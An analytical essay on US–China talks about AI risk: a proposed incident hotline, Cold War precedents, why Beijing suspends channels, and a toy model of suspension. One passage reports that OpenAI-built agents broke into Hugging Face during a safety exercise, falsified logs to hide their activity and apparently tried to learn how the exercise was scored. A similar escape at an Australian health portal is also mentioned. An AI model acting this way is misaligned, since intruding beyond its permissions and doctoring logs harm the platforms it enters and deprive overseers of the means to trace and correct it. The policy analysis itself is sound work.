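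A week later, much was still undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction. But he wrote that if runaway agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack.

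Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks. The account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which may or may not cover AI.

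American officials described larger results. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", although in September he had wanted to leave things alone. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Bessent said on the same day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Lima commitment is firmer for now because both governments published it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control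 of military SI* notes that no written statement from Shenzhen contained the new commitment, and Beijing has yet to confirm it.

It is also unclear whether Shenzhen was the "next exchange" that the governments had promised. In September Bessent had expected senior officials to meet there to discuss AI risks and the emergency line. But the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had fixed the next dialogue for 27 November. Officials were settling the agenda and participants under the trade mechanism, partly online.

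Other evidence slightly favours the later date. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption still described the dialogue as set for November. But the caption may only repeat the September announcement, and the accounts cited here do not establish whether anyone met on the 27th. If officials did meet, the result to look for would be a joint definition of an incident or a pair of named contact offices.

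### The talks that Beijing stopped

The AI dialogue is young and has not yet been through a serious crisis. To see how the two governments behave in one, we have to look at their older channels, several of which Beijing closed in 2022 and 2024.

On 1 September 2021, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke by video to John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, who was visiting Tianjin. Wang said Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but warned that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. He was linking climate cooperation to the rest of the relationship, though he phrased this as a forecast. The two governments still issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow ten weeks later.

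Eleven months after the warning, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. On 5 August 2022, two days after she left, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced its response. China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five fields that had little to do with Taiwan, including climate change and drug control.

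| Channel | Beijing stopped it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | August 2022 | November 2022, after Biden and Xi met in Bali |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | August 2022 | Agreed in November 2023; a working group met in January 2024 |
| Defence policy talks | August 2022 | January 2024 |
| Talks on safety at sea and in the air | August 2022 | April 2024 |
| Calls between theatre commanders | August 2022 | September 2024 |
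| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | August 2022 | A large charter flight left the United States in June 2024 |
| Legal assistance and work on transnational crime | August 2022 | No clear date |
| Arms control and nonproliferation consultations | July 2024 | Unclear |

Climate talks resumed after just over three months. Kerry went to Beijing in July 2023, and that November the two governments published a joint statement setting up a working group. Trump later damaged this channel by ordering US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025.

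The military talks resumed after 17 to 25 months. One of them, held under a 1998 maritime agreement, has much the same purpose as the annual US–Soviet naval reviews. The Soviet Union missed one of those reviews in 1985, but China stayed away from the maritime talks for far longer, even though Chinese and American ships and aircraft were often encountering each other in the South China Sea. Practical need alone evidently does not keep a channel open if one government thinks closing it sends a useful signal.

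Both governments have postponed or refused meetings. In February 2023 the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese surveillance balloon appeared over the United States. That June China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused a formal meeting with his American counterpart in Singapore. Beijing wanted Washington to first remove obstacles such as its sanctions on Li. Most of the military talks resumed only after the Woodside summit in November 2023, where the two presidents also agreed to talk about AI.

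In 2022 Beijing suspended cooperation with Washington on several subjects, including drugs and the repatriation of illegal immigrants. In Shenzhen, Xi later praised the results of cooperation on both. A suspension therefore doesn't prove that a government finds a channel worthless, and Beijing may suspend one because Washington wants it.

Of the US–China talks that have been suspended, those halted in July 2024 were the closest in subject to the old US–Soviet consultations. American and Chinese officials had met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first talks on arms control and nonproliferation in years. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had put off discussion of a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. A State Department spokesman replied that China was following Russia's lead in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes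 continued.

Moscow broke off arms control talks in late 1983 over the new American missiles in Europe, but it continued nonproliferation talks in 1984. Beijing stopped a single channel that covered both arms control and nonproliferation because of an unrelated dispute. The Chinese decision shows that unrelated disputes can stop nonproliferation talks. But the comparison is uneven, because the US–Soviet nonproliferation talks had been running for about a year when the missiles arrived, while the US–China talks had met only once when Beijing stopped them.

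Four months after this suspension, Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control over nuclear weapons, while Beijing was still refusing to let specialists discuss the weapons themselves. It is unclear whether the specialists' talks have resumed in their old form. KJZZ reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in November 2026 to continue discussing ways to reduce nuclear risks, but this was a separate agreement.

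### Chips

Beijing has closed channels most readily over Taiwan. American controls on advanced chips are more closely related to AI, because companies need large numbers of these chips to train and run powerful models. The Commerce Department introduced broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023, less than a month before the Woodside summit, which Xi still attended. The department added further restrictions on 2 December 2024, and Beijing responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. By then the AI officials had not met for more than six months, so Beijing had no meeting to cancel.

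The next test came on 16 November 2026, just before the Shenzhen summit, when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. The restriction was aimed at overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. It also quotes a Chinese trade scholar, He Weiwen, who said the two governments had to manage the dispute to prevent further deterioration. Xi still met Trump three days later and called for closer work on AI risks.

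Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He said the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence was still the Nvidia H200, a second-tier chip. Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

Beijing has so far complained about chip controls at meetings, as it did in Geneva, rather than refusing to attend because of them. But officials have held only two confirmed rounds of talks, so it has had few opportunities to refuse.

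## Whether a channel on AI risk could be kept apart from the rivalry

China has kept meeting with the United States while objecting to its chip controls, but a crisis over Taiwan would put much more strain on an AI channel. People who follow the talks disagree about how long a channel could last, largely because they disagree about whether AI is mainly a danger to both countries, as the spread of nuclear weapons was to the superpowers, or mainly a source of national power, as missiles were. The two governments might keep discussing a shared danger even when relations were bad, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1984, but they would probably stop talking about AI if they saw it mainly as a source of power.

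### A danger to both countries

The United States and China would both lose if criminals used AI to shut down hospitals, if terrorists used it to make a biological weapon, or if a system escaped its developers' control. Neither can prevent this alone, because software crosses borders and a victim often cannot tell who sent it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this case to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him: "no leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone". Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then find ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally build a global alert system. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

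Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome. Their companies sell closed models, which customers can use but not download, and Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements the two men propose. Bessent, who negotiates for Washington, makes a more modest case. According to The Straits Times, he said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Ten days later he said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

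### What a channel would have carried in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was the sort of accident hopeful observers have in mind. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

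The two governments agreed on the incident channel only in September. If it had already been working, Washington still could not have warned Beijing before 16 July unless Hugging Face had told it privately about the break-in. On that day, it could have told Beijing that agents of unknown origin had broken into a platform that Chinese developers also use, and asked whether anything similar had happened on Chinese networks. The developers could then have checked whether anyone had tampered with the models they had uploaded.

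Washington could not have sent the more important message until 20 July. It could then have told Beijing that the agents belonged to OpenAI, a private company that was trying to contain them, and that no government had sent them. Explaining what the agents had been doing would have taken longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that they seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the exercise was scored.

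It is unclear who in Beijing would have received these messages, since neither government has publicly named an office. It is also unclear whether Washington would have had to send them. The experts whom VOA interviewed would draw the line in different places:

- Paul Triolo, who works on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested notifying the other government when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. The break-in clearly meets that test.
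- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in probably falls short.
- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separated accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The break-in was an accident, but on 16 July nobody could have known this.

The agents attacked a company based in the United States, so Beijing could wait for an explanation. If they had broken into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have asked Washington about it at once, and for about a week US officials could only have answered that they did not know. Even the later explanation would have been hard to prove, because the agents had tampered with the logs that would normally be evidence. In a tense week, a suspicious government might have taken the delay and the damaged logs as signs of a cover-up.

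The two governments could also use a channel to reassure each other about events that only look like attacks. In the autumn of 2026, American banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies suffered outages. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes them to patches for software flaws that AI had found. If similar patches took down a Chinese payment system, Beijing might suspect Washington, and a short technical message could help dispel that suspicion.

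The case for a channel is therefore good, but a channel would not have stopped the July attack or done much to help the defenders. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend the platform with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. The team instead used an open model from China, which anyone could download. This was the most practical Chinese help in the incident, and it involved no action by either government.

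### The object of the competition

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful. He argued after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thought dialogue could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

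Bessent's own statements support McGuire's point. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) appeared in June, three months before he opened the dialogue with He Lifeng. Bessent has to protect an American lead in AI while discussing common dangers with China. Richard Kennedy, who led the American side of the nonproliferation consultations, was not also responsible for beating Moscow in a race to build reactors.

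The comparison with arms control fits some AI subjects better than others. A rule about military AI could change the balance between the two countries, much as a limit on missiles did. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A requirement to wait for a human would most disadvantage whichever side gained most from speed. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects is less sensitive, although a good test can reveal what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. A warning that an agent has escaped would reveal the least, though a full account of how it broke in could help another attacker do the same.

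McGuire's argument is therefore strong against a broad dialogue but weaker against an incident line. The naval reviews and the Cold War hotline also dealt directly with the rivalry, and the two powers kept them because an accident could have hurt both. An AI incident line resembles those channels more than it does the nonproliferation consultations.

### Keeping it small

Triolo's position lies between those of Amodei and McGuire. He told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when tensions rose, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. He thought it would probably need dedicated technical staff, who might work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also had modest hopes, and called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit".

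George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar point about the relationship as a whole. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, he suggested starting with something easier than AI or chips, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. This might improve relations, but it would delay the AI talks until other subjects had progressed, and a channel for handling accidents is most useful when trust is low.

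The fate of the US–Soviet scientific exchanges and the US–China maritime talks showed that a narrow, technical agenda is not enough by itself to keep a channel apart from the rivalry. The case for a small channel is stronger with the added condition that each side must need it about equally. Neither Triolo nor Bresnick claimed that smallness alone would save a channel, and Triolo's worry about sensitive information is partly that one side would learn more than it disclosed.

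### Testing the Cold War conditions

Both governments fairly clearly need a channel, but they may not need it equally. According to Roytburg, Washington proposed the notification mechanism, and Xi asked in Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI safety. But American companies lead in AI, so the most capable systems to escape control are likely to be American at first. The two escapes that VOA describes, at Hugging Face and at an Australian government health data portal, both involved OpenAI's agents. Washington might therefore send many warnings and receive few. It would still benefit if Beijing became less likely to mistake an American accident for an attack, but politicians in Washington might see only the information going to China.

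A channel on AI risk would focus only partly on third parties. Terrorists and criminal gangs resemble the third states of the 1980s in that neither government has to defend them. An escaped AI system is different because it comes from a company in one of the two countries. Even a discussion of criminals can turn into a quarrel about whose models they use, as Bessent's complaint about "dangerous" Chinese models suggests.

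Nuclear weapons still seem easier to agree on than military AI. *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration after meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, promising to discuss preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI has no such text.

American and Chinese AI talks are conspicuous. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" from the White House briefing room and told reporters that the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ. The earlier summits that year combined better communication on AI risk with tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce until 10 January 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that new chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could all strain the détente. AI is also a domestic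 issue, as American voters from both parties have opposed unlimited building of data centres, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in Congress, wants a pause in advanced development. Visibility gives a leader more to gain by cancelling the talks, though it should not doom them by itself, as the grain sales to Moscow showed.

Neither side has standing officials for AI risk, as Washington had Kennedy for nonproliferation. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, and a vice premier responsible for trade led it in New York. The American officials have been changing too. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, helped lead the response to Mythos and carried out a June order meant to give the government more information about new models before their release. In November the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. She may know the technical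 side better, but anyone in Beijing who had got to know Cairncross would have to start again with her.

The presidents' frequent meetings have given the two sides a place to meet. The presidents met three times in 2026 before the end of November and expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. These meetings are a weak substitute for the IAEA Board, which met regardless of the state of US–Soviet relations, because a summit is among the first things a government would reconsider in a crisis.

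The organisations that might replace the Board are dividing into American and Chinese sides. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an opinion article, puts its membership at 37 by November. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding arrangement with 26 signatories that is meant to reduce dependence on China in chip and mineral supply chains. Some countries take part in both groups, and Australia agreed to its own AI dialogue with Beijing days after signing a Pax Silica declaration. But American and Chinese officials do not meet regularly in either group.

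### Companies, open models and missing rules

Governments in the 1980s usually knew what nuclear goods their countries were exporting. American exporters were often private companies, but they needed licences. An AI company may be the only one to know that a dangerous event has happened, and it may have reason to keep quiet. Triolo therefore thinks each government must require its major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments agree on a threshold for sharing the reports. The American order of June 2026 concerned models before their release. It might not have been enough in July, when OpenAI had to work out for itself what its agents had done.

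Governments could list a material such as heavy water, measure it and ask for seals on it. None of these steps works for an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines, and no government can count the copies or recall them.

There are also respectable arguments for open models. Delangue told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Developing countries made a similar complaint about nuclear supplier controls. Beijing would find it awkward to join Washington in restricting open models after promising to share AI with those countries.

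Advanced chips are closer to heavy water, because they are physical goods that exporters can count. But the United States restricts them to hold China back, and easing the restrictions was among Xi's main requests in September. The AI goods that would be easiest to put on a common list are therefore the ones the two countries are competing over most openly. The new American rule on renting chips abroad also shows how hard it is to control computing power by watching shipments.

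AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors, which is a serious gap for any promise of restraint. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding. The two governments would also have to decide which military operations count as major and how much a human must do to be "involved".

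Verification matters less for an incident line, because a government that receives a warning can search its own networks for the intruder. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline without inspections. Amodei would have governments build verification before an alert system, but Washington and Beijing have chosen to start with alerts, which is probably the easier order for rivals. They lack an agreed rule like the one the US and Soviet navies had. Without one, an official who receives a warning late, or not at all, cannot point to a promise that the other side has broken.

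### A crisis over Taiwan

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that Washington should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, Global Times reported. The suspension condition, g + λ·v(other) > v(own), can show how different channels might fare if a disruption came. Under this condition, a government suspends a channel when the value of the gesture (g) plus λ times its rival's loss is greater than its own loss.

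The following numbers are invented. In an ordinary month, suppose Beijing's λ is 0.2 and the gesture is worth at most 1. Every channel in the table would then survive. In the crisis, λ rises to 0.6, and the gesture becomes worth more for the channels that people notice.

| Channel | Worth to Beijing | Worth to Washington | Beijing leaves if g exceeds | g in the crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
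| Incident line that both need equally | 8 | 8 | 3.2 | 1 | Stays |
| Incident line that Washington needs more | 5 | 9 | −0.4 | 1 | Suspends |
| Expert working group | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | Suspends |
| Experts meeting beside a multilateral body | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 1 | Stays |
| Senior dialogue held within trade talks | 5 | 7 | 0.8 | 6 | Suspends |
| Talks among non-officials | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Stays |

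The two incident lines have nearly the same total value and the same low profile, but Beijing cuts only the one that Washington needs more. The experts in the third and fourth rows could be the same people. They keep meeting in the fourth row because both delegations are attending a larger meeting anyway, so Beijing gains less by keeping its experts at home.

A crisis would also make a way of explaining accidents more valuable, because with warships around Taiwan, either side might mistake a runaway AI agent in its power grid for the start of an attack. If the incident line became worth 12 to both governments, Beijing's threshold would rise from 3.2 to 4.8, making the line safer. If it became worth 12 only to Washington, the threshold would fall to 0.8, and Beijing would cut the line. An American plea to keep the line open could therefore do harm, unless Beijing was just as worried about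 accidents.

If both sides valued the line equally, at 8, and the gesture was worth 1, Beijing would still cut the line once λ passed 0.875. The condition also applies to Washington, which might want to suspend talks after a Chinese blockade. Its leaders would struggle to explain to Congress why Bessent was still discussing best practices with He Lifeng.

The table may overstate how safe quiet channels are. In August 2022 Beijing stopped eight channels in one announcement, including some that few people had heard of, perhaps because each addition made the list look more severe. For an obscure channel, g may be small when a government considers that channel alone and larger when officials are looking for channels to add to a list.

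### What each design would need

Incident notification could survive only if it gave Beijing and Washington as little as possible to cancel. Two permanently staffed offices could exchange short messages in a fixed format, covering when an incident began, which systems it had reached, whether the agent was still running and how to recognise it. The messages could leave out how the agent had escaped, which would address Triolo's concern about sensitive information. Regular test messages would show that the line worked and make silence noticeable. Sisson thought that news of an incident in nuclear command systems or similar infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, but less serious warnings could stay with the technicians.

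The offices would need to settle all this in advance, along with rules requiring companies to report to them. These offices should also be separate from the military lines. Beijing cut several military contacts over Taiwan in 2022, and an AI office inside the defence ministry might stop answering too. The design makes a public suspension less attractive, but a government could still leave the line connected and ignore it.

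Expert working groups could do more, because members could compare tests, argue about definitions and learn whom to trust. They would also be easier to suspend. Regularly scheduled meetings may have helped the US–Soviet consultations, but a government that wants to protest may cancel one. To survive a Taiwan crisis, a group would need leaders with permanent posts and a record of results that both governments would not want to lose. It would also be safer if kept separate from trade talks. More realistically, it might be designed to restart easily, with the same members and agenda, after some months without meetings.

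The United States and China could hold talks alongside a multilateral body only if both attended it for other reasons and it met often. The United Nations is the obvious candidate, since both are permanent members of the Security Council and the UN already has a scientific panel on AI. But Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so American officials may have little business to conduct there. Annual summits, such as the APEC meeting that Vietnam will host in 2027, are too rare for technical work. Talks of this kind would survive a crisis better than a working group, but they cannot begin until both governments participate in a suitable body.

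Talks among non-officials (Track 2), or among officials and non-officials together (Track 1.5), require the least from governments. They need money, visas and participants who can reach decision-makers at home. Liao told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and said that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". Scholars and engineers could do much of this work without waiting for a summit. They could also keep in touch while official groups were suspended, as long as neither government treated their contacts as suspicious. That would be harder in late 2026, when Washington was caught up in spying allegations around the chipmaker Nvidia that Beijing called groundless. They could help design an incident line and revive a working group, but they could not speak for a government when its rival needed to know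 whether an attack was deliberate.
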